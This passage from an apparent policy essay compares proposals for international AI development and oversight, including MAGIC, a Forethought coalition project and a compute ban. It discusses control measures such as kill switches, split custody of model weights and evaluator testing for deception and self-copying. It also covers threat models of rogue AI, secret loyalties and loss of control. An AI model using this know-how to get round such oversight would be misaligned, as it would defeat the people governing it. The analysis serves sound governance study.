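Bengio's main reason for having several laboratories was to avoid a single point of failure. If one of the democracies collapsed, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the other laboratories would have similarly capable systems to oppose it. He also expected research to move faster with mild competition between groups that share their results, as it does in universities. He warned that rules allowing only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems could give whoever controls those laboratories too much power, so he treated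 their governance as a crucial part of the plan.

Hausenloy and colleagues offer a similar arrangement as a fallback, citing other work by Bengio. MAGIC could consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They note that this would make security and control harder, but do not say when they would prefer it to a single site.

Having several laboratories instead of one could greatly increase the risk of theft. Suppose each laboratory had a 2% chance every year of having its models stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft would be 2% a year with one laboratory and about 15% with eight. Since the laboratories would share their progress, one theft could expose most of what they all knew.

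Also, a balance of power between laboratories protects people only if defence is about as easy as attack. Several friendly AIs might stop a rogue one from taking over computer networks, but they might not save many lives if it released an engineered virus before anyone noticed. Even so, Bengio's network protects against capture and seizure much better than a single facility does, because anyone who took over one laboratory would still face the others.

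Bengio still counts concentrated power among three kinds of catastrophic risk in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), alongside destructive acts by weak groups and loss of control to rogue AIs. He also co-authored Abecassis and colleagues' plan, in which mid-sized "bridge powers" would jointly build their own frontier models to protect their sovereignty. This would make them less dependent on the United States and China, but it would also add a competitor to the race that MAGIC is supposed to end.

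### Should there be one Western project?

In a 2024 note, Forethought concluded that merging Western countries' AGI projects into one would have very unclear effects, but would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation might achieve much of the same effect. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing American models or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Pausing would also be politically harder if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

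The effect on security is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from government agencies, but it would attract more serious attacks. A very large project could employ so many people in so many buildings that it would be easier to infiltrate than several small ones.

MAGIC would avoid part of this problem if China joined, since the United States and China would no longer be racing. But the risk of concentrated power would be greater under MAGIC than under the note's proposal, which assumes at least one rival project outside the West.

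Forethought considers several ways to limit a single project. The project could train models and test their safety, then let many private companies adapt the models and compete to sell them. The law could also bar it from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. These measures would keep some of the benefits of competition, but Forethought considers them weaker than real rivals. A powerful project may face no penalty for breaking a rule, while a company loses business if it ignores its competitors.

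The conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledges that many people's estimates are higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project halves this risk but makes a permanent dictatorship 8 percentage points more likely. If the original risk is 10%, the project reduces it by only 5 points, less than the added risk of dictatorship. If the original risk is 40%, the project reduces it by 20 points. Assuming the two disasters are equally bad, a single project is better whenever the original risk is above 16%.

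MAGIC's supporters would put the risk well above that. Forethought would also dispute the first assumption, because it doubts that a merger would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It concludes that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

### An international project compared with its rivals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes a more favourable view of a project overseen by several governments. It compares a coalition of democracies, including the United States, with three alternatives.

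| Alternative | What an international project would improve | What it might make worse |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits on any one country's power, legitimacy, sharing of benefits, possibly a longer lead | Bureaucracy, slower or less competent decisions, security with more countries involved |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time to deal with risks, possibly better security | Concentration and abuse of power, less innovation |
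| Project led by the UN | Political feasibility, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, no deadlock in the Security Council | Legitimacy, the chance of including China |

The note tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option. It concludes more firmly that people should work out the details in advance, in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to act. MAGIC, with membership open to every country, is more like the UN-led project than Forethought's coalition. It would therefore have a better claim to legitimacy than the coalition, but would be less likely to be created.

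Forethought prefers democracies partly because few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a majority of a coalition's leaders is less likely to want this than a single leader chosen at random. This argument is good if the leaders decide together. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to become a dictator, the chance that a majority did would be below 0.1%. But Forethought's design gives the United States enough votes to make ordinary decisions alone, so the protection largely disappears for those decisions.

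### The design of "Intelsat for AGI"

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because of their role in making advanced chips. China could become an ordinary member. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could join later.

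Members would invest in the project and receive shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, less than 2% each on average. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10%, with half of that divided equally among them and half by population. Other members, including large companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would not get votes.

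Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the moratorium threshold, unless the project gave permission and inspectors checked that the model could not automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project that respected this limit would receive limited access to models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would stop all AI-related trade with countries that broke it.

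The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop when it needed to. By contrast, MAGIC would wait for a proof of safety. Forethought's draft treaty relies instead on a responsible scaling policy, the kind of commitment that Miotti and Wasil rejected.

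Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (at least six of the nine governments). The draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement.

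This omission could determine whether the United States needs other members' support for major decisions. With 52% of all votes, it would need nearly 15 more percentage points, so almost all the other founders or some later members would have to agree. But the project would sell 23% of its shares gradually, and shares bought by companies would carry no votes. If officials counted only the votes that governments actually held, the nine founders would begin with 67 points between them, and the United States would have 78% of the total, enough under the draft treaty to make even major decisions alone.

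The United States could also block any major decision, because no vote could reach two thirds without it. These decisions include amending the treaty and enforcing its agreements, so the other members could not vote to enforce the rules against the United States.

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights (parameters) and give each founder a part, and using the weights would require six of the nine founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI.

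### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its American member, the company Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes and managed the system. On important matters, Comsat also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. The members agreed from the start that these terms were temporary. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped any single member's vote at 40%.

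Intelsat shows that a small group can start quickly by giving the leading country most of the control, and that the leading country may later accept less control. It also shows that such a monopoly may not last. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. In 1984 the US government decided to allow competing satellite systems, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

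The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on power. Members' shares in Intelsat depended on how much they used it, and the American share fell as other countries' use grew. Nobody could use a communications satellite to take control of the other members. But a country that had AGI first might extend its lead during the temporary period and have no need to renegotiate.

Forethought expects many details of its proposal to be wrong and describes the membership as unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. Its main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. It also admits that other countries' threats to make the United States join, such as withholding chip-making equipment, look unlikely today. The author described the note as unfinished and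 did not plan to take it further.

### Which safeguards would help?

The four safeguards below would protect against different abuses, and none of them covers every case.

| Safeguard | Capture by a member state | Seizure by staff or leaders | Seizure by the host state | A ban that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split custody of weights | Some protection | Prevents simple theft, but not secret loyalties | Protects stored models, but not running ones | None |
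| Supermajority votes | Good protection for major decisions | Little | None | Can make the ban harder to lift |
| Published rules | Makes abuse easier to see | Some, if inspectors can check the training | None | Some protection |
| Expiry date | Weak once a member has a decisive lead | None | None | Good protection |

Split custody has the firmest technical basis. Forethought does not specify a method, but the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable one in 1979. Suppose the number k is the key that decrypts the weights. A computer chooses five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and forms the curve:

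f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each of the nine founders receives one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and find the key, k. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about k, because every possible key would remain equally likely. A host state that seized the stored files would have only encrypted data.

The protection weakens when the project uses the model, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights. During training, the company doing the work would have those weights in its data centre for months. Special hardware can keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor, but a government with physical control of the building might eventually defeat it. Kill switches could help during training if the host could not disconnect them first. But Forethought does not say how many leaders would have to agree to use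 them, and if one were enough, any founder could threaten to stop the project to get its way.

Supermajority votes make it harder for a member to win a formal decision in its favour, but they don't stop an engineer from training a secret loyalty into a model, which requires no vote. They can also protect incumbents, because if lifting the ban requires two thirds of the votes, a member with just over a third can keep it in place indefinitely.

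An expiry date reverses that advantage, because the members who want to keep the ban then have to win the vote. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first arrangements should be temporary, so that governments do not lock in the world's institutions before they understand the technology. The draft treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But the project is also meant to build superintelligence eventually, and it could do so within those five years. The treaty's expiry would not take such a system away from whoever controlled it, so the treaty would need to expire before AGI, or at least before the project trained anything much stronger.

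If the consortium published its rules, outsiders could judge it against them. The rules could state whose instructions a model must refuse, who may use it and what evidence would end the ban. Forethought's draft would forbid making the AI loyal to any single country or person. Inspectors would need to see the training data and records to check such a rule, but MAGIC would keep both secret. Members could give that access to a separate team that has a different employer and can report to every government on its own authority, though this would weaken security somewhat.

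Secret loyalties would still be the hardest abuse to prevent, because inspectors may not know how to find one in a model that nobody fully understands. Bengio's network would have an advantage over a single laboratory, because scientists from its other laboratories could help inspect a suspected one. Having built comparable systems, they would know better than most inspectors where to look, and they would not depend on the suspected laboratory's managers for their jobs.

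## Can the consortium and the moratorium work without each other?

MAGIC combines a shared laboratory with a ban on advanced AI development elsewhere, two measures that other people propose separately. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that each needs the other. Without the ban, the laboratory would compete with companies not slowed by similar safety measures, and it would have to become less cautious or fall behind. Without the laboratory, governments might stop dangerous development, but nobody would be working towards the benefits of advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues say they want "careful stewardship" rather than absolute prohibition.

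They also make a stronger claim, that halting unchecked development requires a single facility as well as a moratorium. They argue that governments need constant oversight of the people doing the training in order to stop a training run when a dangerous ability appears. This explains why any advanced development that continues should happen in one place, but not why any has to continue.

Two of the proposals' own comparisons support a ban without a shared laboratory. Governments can regulate biological weapons without first building them, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits such weapons without having a shared laboratory. The Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty for years and got away with it because the treaty had no inspectors, a problem that a laboratory would not have solved.

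The other comparison is with leaded petrol. Unleaded petrol was less competitive at first but overtook leaded petrol after governments restricted lead. Competing oil companies made the unleaded fuel, so a ban can favour a safer product without creating a monopoly. But those companies already knew how to make unleaded petrol, whereas nobody knows how to build the safe systems that MAGIC is supposed to develop.

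### Laboratories that stay out of the race

A consortium does not have to compete with AI companies. In July 2023, three months before the MAGIC proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described two international bodies that could work alongside them. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind led the paper, and his co-authors included Bengio and people working for OpenAI.

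The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies to bring advanced AI to people the market serves badly, such as speakers of languages that existing models handle poorly. It could develop its own systems, buy access from frontier developers, or pay them to adapt their products. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poor countries. Governments could reserve membership for countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI, which is a smaller version of the bargain MAGIC would offer.

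The AI Safety Project would be a research laboratory modeled on CERN and ITER. The American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries would join later. It would have its own computing power and engineers, but would get the most advanced models through agreements with the companies that built them. Ho and colleagues do not estimate the cost of either body.

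The Safety Project would not have to keep up with the companies, because it would study their models. The Collaborative could also avoid competing with them if it bought models instead of building them. The objection that a consortium without a ban is just another competitor therefore need not apply to either. But both would depend on the companies for access to models. Some safety research, such as red teaming, needs only the online access that a customer gets. Research into a model's internal workings needs the weights, which a company may refuse to share because a researcher could copy them. To reduce that risk, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, separating research teams and using older models where possible.

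A safety laboratory could also make the companies less safe by hiring away the researchers who understand their systems best. Ho and colleagues propose letting researchers hold posts at both the laboratory and a company. The Collaborative might spread technology that can do serious harm. A system able to defend countries against dangerous AI could be exceptionally useful to an attacker, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some states. In many poor countries, a lack of infrastructure and training holds people back more than a lack of access to models, so the money might do more good if spent on other kinds of aid.

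Chatham House, the London policy institute, has similar doubts about a "CERN for AI" devoted to safety. Such a laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for information and might learn of new dangers late. Good researchers might prefer to work where the newest models are. Chatham House mentions the aerospace industry, where companies have to share information to meet safety requirements. If governments required AI companies to do the same, a safety laboratory could do much of its work without a moratorium, and the requirement would be far easier to agree on than a moratorium.

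### Laboratories that would compete with companies

Other plans would have governments build advanced models themselves. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a European CERN for AI, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) sets out how one might work. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members with access only to less sensitive work.

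The laboratory would build general-purpose models reliable enough for hospitals, manufacturers and public services. It would also design hardware and develop applications, such as systems for managing power grids. At least a quarter of its resources would go to fundamental research, including research into how models work internally. The Centre for Future Generations estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Since AI chips last about four years, much of this spending would recur.

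The plan does not assume that the laboratory would lead the field from the start. Its directors would pursue several risky methods at once, on the view that the effort would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of the programmes met their goals. The laboratory would need to avoid the hiring rules that have hampered other European bodies. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, had only 36 staff at the end of a recruitment drive and blamed a shortage of specialists.

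Europe would have to go far beyond its existing programme. The EU limits computing investment in each of its "AI Factories" to €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in early 2025, when OpenAI was building clusters with more than 100,000. In November 2026, von der Leyen said Europe planned seven much larger "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is close to the proposed laboratory's budget, but it would pay for computing centres rather than a single research institution.

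The multinational partnership that Abecassis and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is more openly competitive. Its members would be countries with strong researchers but too little computing power to stay at the frontier alone. They would build general-purpose models at a few core facilities and could license them to companies in member states. The authors give no total budget, but they project what the leading developers will have to spend:

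| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projection starts from estimates for xAI's Grok models and assumes that the cost of a training run grows 2.4-fold a year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold, in line with past trends. The projected costs are for one run and one cluster, but a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. The cost of a run also excludes salaries. The projection may also be too low, since Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the projected cost for that year.

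Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to keep up by pooling computing power and specialist data, attracting researchers home and betting on new methods. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people born in those countries who have built their careers at American companies.

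Computing power would be the harder problem. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s in Epoch AI's data, and the other G7 countries together had about 79,000. The partnership was counting on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Even if each of those 500,000 chips did the work of three H100s, the five sites together would only match the world's largest data centre in November 2026. The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies.

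The authors concede that their countries would probably have to invest much more to keep up as frontier AI advances. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that an alternative to American and Chinese AI would be viable only if the middle powers agreed on standards for buying and using AI, so that they could pool their purchasing power.

Abecassis and colleagues accept the race because their main aim is to avoid dependence on the United States or China. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026 showed that this dependence is a real danger. A partnership slightly behind the frontier could still protect its members from such an order, so it could achieve that aim without making anyone else's AI safer.

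Both plans also dispute the safety tax, on the grounds that reliability will attract customers, particularly in industries where mistakes are expensive. This is plausible for faults that harm the customer. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer errors in diagnosis, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Hausenloy and colleagues have a stronger case about this second kind of safety, where the customer bears little of the risk.

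### A large lead instead of a ban

Governments and companies could also merge the competing projects. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and co-authored Ho's paper, suggests in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a small coalition of companies and countries could grow until it became the leading developer. The coalition would first secure its chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, build systems well beyond human intelligence, and distribute smaller versions around the world.

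The merged project could take its time over safety without a legal monopoly, because it would be so far ahead that smaller projects could not catch up even if they ignored safety altogether. This is the best answer to the claim that a consortium without a ban is just one more competitor, because the consortium would have absorbed most of the others.

How long the project could wait depends on its lead in computing power and on how fast its rivals improve. Suppose it stops with L times as much training compute as its nearest rival. The rival's compute grows by a factor of g a year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e. The rival catches up after:

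t = log L ÷ log(g × e) years

Epoch AI estimates g at fivefold a year and e at tenfold. At those rates, a tenfold lead lasts about seven months and a hundredfold lead about 14. Either lead might last longer in practice, because the merger would leave rivals with fewer chips and less published research to copy, but theft could end it almost at once.

Scher and colleagues reach a similar figure for a related case, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That might be enough time to fix a known fault, but MAGIC is supposed to wait as long as it takes to find a proof of safety. Forethought's coalition project would also rely on a lead, yet it would still forbid others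 to train above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission.

Brundage would also have to persuade the leading companies to join. He says the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits corporate and national interests. In late 2026, the leading companies have more revenue to lose from a merger than they did when he wrote.

### A ban without a laboratory

Their proposal, as Scher and colleagues describe it, would start with the ban alone. The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its governing Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in most others. They also propose inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and economic sanctions if those fail.

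Developers would need approval for each training run between the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would track new chips and search for existing ones, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to them. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant chip features that could eventually reduce the number of inspections.

Inspectors would also enforce the ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They could allow only approved methods in monitored training runs and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

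The halt could last decades. Before ending it, governments might want years of successes in alignment research and wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open, and leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

Under this design, a ban would not cut people off from the benefits of AI, because they could keep using the models they already had. Hausenloy and colleagues make a similar point about their moratorium, which would not cover narrow systems such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection. The benefits that remain under a ban have also grown since 2023, because the models of late 2026 can do far more than GPT-4. People would still lose any further benefits from more advanced systems, and Scher and colleagues accept that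 loss.

Less obviously, a long halt without a laboratory would hinder the search for safer kinds of AI. MAGIC's researchers would look for systems that are safer by design, and they would have to train them to find out whether they worked. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, inspectors would treat a new training method as suspicious in any run above 10²² FLOP. Researchers could still study existing models, but they would need an exemption to test a replacement on a large scale. Governments would have to decide who could have an exemption and where the work could happen, and it would be sensible to choose a secure international laboratory.

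Scher and colleagues come close to this answer when they list a "globally-monitored AI development project" as a possible condition for ending the halt. They do not describe the project, but one that builds advanced AI under international supervision would look a lot like MAGIC.

They also admit that the ban could fail before these conditions are met. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might decide that resuming their own work was less dangerous than waiting. Because the agreement would leave existing chips in place so that people could use today's models, a country that broke the rules could start a large training run quickly. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might delay such a country by a decade or more, but it would also take away the benefits that make the ban tolerable.

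### Later attempts to combine them

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another proposal from 2023, would also combine a ban with a shared laboratory. Its compute limits would fall over time to account for better training methods, and its members would pool their experts in a joint AI safety laboratory. That laboratory would have a narrower purpose than MAGIC's, which includes building the world's most capable systems.

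*A Narrow Path* keeps the order of Miotti's draft treaty, with the ban first. Governments would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years, and would also ban AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems or can reliably escape human control. Once the prohibition is in place, the next phase would create an international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), which takes over MAGIC's role.

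A deterrence strategy from 2026 builds on MAGIC and keeps both the consortium and the moratorium. An international organisation would move most of the world's frontier computing power to a few supervised sites. Development above a compute threshold would be legal only there, and the threshold would fall as training methods improved. The organisation would also monitor how people used the finished models, which the MAGIC proposal hardly addresses.

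Its main addition is a way for member states to stop the organisation itself. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing sites remotely. The organisation would also put the sites far from cities, so that a state could destroy them with missiles as a last resort without killing many people. This fills a gap in MAGIC, which has no stated procedure for halting its own training runs.

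This approach would create a new risk of war. To help bring the system about, France and Britain would announce in advance that they might act against dangerous AI projects elsewhere, first with economic pressure and sabotage and eventually with force. The United States might read that as a threat from its allies, and a missile strike on its data centres could lead to nuclear retaliation. A low voting threshold for the off-switches would also let a group of rivals shut down useful work for political reasons.

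| Design | Ban on other developers | Shared laboratory | Members | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes | Yes, the only legal builder | Open to all states, with few in the most advanced research | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | No | Optional, since it could buy access | Governments and companies | None |
| AI Safety Project | No | Yes, for safety research | The US, Britain, companies and civil society first | None |
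| European CERN for AI | No | Yes | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | None |
| Abecassis and colleagues | No | Yes, at a few sites | Mid-sized powers | None |
| Brundage | No | Yes, through a merger | A growing group of companies and countries | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Possibly, when the halt ends | The US and China first, then as many states as possible | Ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²² |
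| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | Yes | Yes, for safety | States that sign | Falls over time |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes | Yes, in a later phase | States that sign | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2026 deterrence strategy | Yes | Yes, at supervised sites | Open to all states | Falls as methods improve |

### When the two halves need each other

MAGIC's first task, building a provably safe system at GPT-4's level, does not require a moratorium, because GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 in late 2026 with about a thousandth of its original compute, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could supply that in under six weeks. The rate is uncertain, and a safer design might need many experiments and more compute for each. But a few governments could probably afford the research without stopping other developers' work.

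Competition could still interfere with the consortium. ARIA was not selling anything, yet it dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme because commercial models were improving so quickly. A public laboratory can lose its funders' interest as a company can lose customers. A moratorium would protect it from this, but a long-term budget would also help and would be much easier to obtain.

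The ban becomes necessary when the laboratory tries to go beyond existing systems, because it would then bear the safety tax while competing directly with companies that did not. This is the strongest part of Hausenloy and colleagues' argument, and none of the designs without a ban answers it convincingly. Brundage's merger comes closest, but it would probably gain only months.

The ban could begin without the laboratory but would be harder to maintain, partly because it would put some of the world's most capable AI researchers out of their chosen work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research, hoping this would make them less tempted to sell what they knew. Most AI researchers could find other well-paid jobs, but the few who cared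 most about building advanced systems might go wherever they could still do it. A shared laboratory would give some of them a legal place to work.

Governments would also need the laboratory, or something like it, to end the ban safely. If they just lifted the limit once alignment research had improved, companies would start racing again from where they had stopped. Governments that began with a ban alone would therefore do better to settle the laboratory's rules early, while nobody expected to use it soon. By the time they were ready to resume development, the countries with the most chips and researchers would be in a strong position to insist on running the laboratory themselves.

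## How would a consortium of risk evaluators work?

Companies would still train frontier models, but the evaluators' consortium would decide who tested each model and what they tested for. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors designed it to organize a testing industry that had barely begun.

### The testers of 2023

"An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI" lists only six outside organisations that were testing frontier models for such risks in September 2023, though the list may not be complete. It defines societal-scale risks as those of widespread harm to nations or other large groups, or to systems such as finance and global supply chains.

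| Organisation | What it tested for | Known partners |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Deception, ability to copy itself to other computers | Anthropic, OpenAI, British government taskforce |
| Apollo Research | Pretending to share its developers' goals | None |
| Palisade Research | Cyberattacks, ability to copy itself | None |
| RAND Corporation | Biological and cyber risks | British government taskforce |
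| Scale AI | Factual accuracy, reasoning, responsibility | None |
| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | Deception, awareness of its own situation | None |

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors credited only RAND, an American research institute, with a strong record of objective research. They wrote that the other five had strong ties to the companies developing the models. Such testers might neglect some risks, such as AI giving a few companies too much economic and political power. The authors accepted that close ties are hard to avoid, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another. One of the authors worked at Apollo Research, so their own group had such a tie.

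Even RAND had a tie to one of the companies. In September 2023 its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was also a trustee.

New testers had trouble getting access to models. OpenAI had a programme for outside researchers, but it was unclear how the company chose them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme, so personal connections mattered a great deal.

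Having more evaluators might not improve testing if developers could choose among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that finding it would cost the developer $500 million in delays. A strict evaluator that finds such an ability 90% of the time would cost the developer an average of $45 million in delays, while a lax one that finds it 30% of the time would cost $15 million. If both could issue the same certificate, a developer that cared only about money would pay the lax evaluator up to $30 million more.

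Gruetzemacher and his co-authors expected this pressure to do more damage over time. Evaluators who rarely find anything invest less in looking, and a company used to clean results becomes less willing to accept a bad one. Some evaluators might report trivial faults to appear thorough. Governments could make the problem worse by basing their rules on the least demanding tests available.

Nobody was coordinating the work, either. Several evaluators might test for deception while none tested whether a model could carry out a long plan. Some duplication helps, because researchers in a young science need to check one another's results, but in 2023 there was no plan for it. Evaluators also had no common definitions, standard report format or shared channel for findings. An evaluator who discovered a dangerous ability could tell personal contacts or publish a paper.

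Governments have since begun to fill part of this gap. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a network of government AI institutes met in San Diego in 2025 to agree on good practice. They agreed, among other things, that an evaluation needs a clear objective. This is a basic point, which suggests that much work remained.

### How a model would pass through the consortium

The consortium would have three objectives. It would act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators, governments and other interested groups, and coordinate their response to dangerous findings. It would set standards quickly, with as little bureaucracy as possible. It would also advise regulators, by helping them develop their own expertise and by certifying evaluators. Certified evaluators would do the testing, since the consortium would lack the capacity to do it all.

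Suppose the consortium had opened in 2024 and a developer wanted to train a model called Heron with 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The developer would apply to the consortium before starting. The consortium could not yet test Heron's abilities, so it would classify the model mainly by its planned compute.

In this scheme, a "frontier" system is large enough that it might have abilities no evaluator has seen before. A "fringe" system is advanced enough to need rigorous testing, but evaluators already know what to expect from models of its size. Heron would count as frontier because it would be larger than any earlier model.

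Evaluators would then test Heron throughout its training. The consortium would use the AI Safety Levels from Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic loosely based on the biosafety levels for American laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If Heron's developer expected it to be a level 2 model, evaluators would look for warning signs of level 3, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Somebody would have to define those signs before training began. Evaluators would also red-team Heron continuously, because Gruetzemacher and his co-authors doubted that anyone could predict every dangerous ability.

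Each evaluator would finish with a report recommending that the consortium approve or reject Heron. The proposal includes no rule for a split decision. If the biology evaluator rejected Heron and two others approved it, a majority vote would let through a model that the only biology specialist considered dangerous. Requiring approval from every evaluator would be safer, since each would test for something different, but then one mistaken evaluator could stop a release.

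Suppose the biology evaluator finds, halfway through training, that Heron can guide a beginner through the hardest steps of growing a dangerous virus. This would trigger a coordinated risk response, in which the consortium would quickly tell other evaluators and frontier developers about the finding, much as security researchers warn one another about unpatched software flaws. If a rival company were training a similar model, its evaluators could immediately check it for the same ability.

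The response might be a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed that developers agree to stop training, evaluating or deploying a model with a dangerous ability, along with any other models that might have it. They described four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance on when they will pause.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails.
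- The law requires developers to test their models and to pause.

The consortium would fit best with the shared auditor or the legal requirement. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors wanted responses other than pausing, but noted that little work had been done on what these should be or who should coordinate them. In Heron's case, the developers might be able to keep training while removing the relevant biology from the training data, or release the model only to approved laboratories.

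Finally, the consortium's evaluators would write a standard, repeatable test for the newly discovered ability, and every later model would have to take it. Once models reached the next safety level, those of Heron's size would become fringe systems. Evaluators would judge them just as strictly, but with settled tests rather than an open-ended search for new abilities.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard that illustrates what a settled test looks like. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A company such as Scale AI could run tests like these on many models, and AI might eventually automate them. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors warned that automation would require AI systems that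 people could trust as testers, which may be very hard to build.

Classifying models by compute causes fewer problems here than it does for MAGIC's cap, because the boundary between frontier and fringe moves. If training methods improve for everyone, smaller models gain abilities that evaluators have already seen in larger ones and can already test for. The classification fails if a smaller developer finds a better method first. DeepSeek used less than a hundredth as much compute for R1 as xAI used for Grok-3, released a month later, yet R1 was among the best models of its time at mathematics and programming. A classification based on compute alone would have put R1 on the fringe, where evaluators would not have searched it for new abilities.

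The authors allow for factors other than compute and for frequent changes to the criteria, so the consortium could have made an exception for R1 if it had known about the new method. They were also unsure how to classify a model made by further training an existing frontier model. That question matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning.

### What happened to the safety levels

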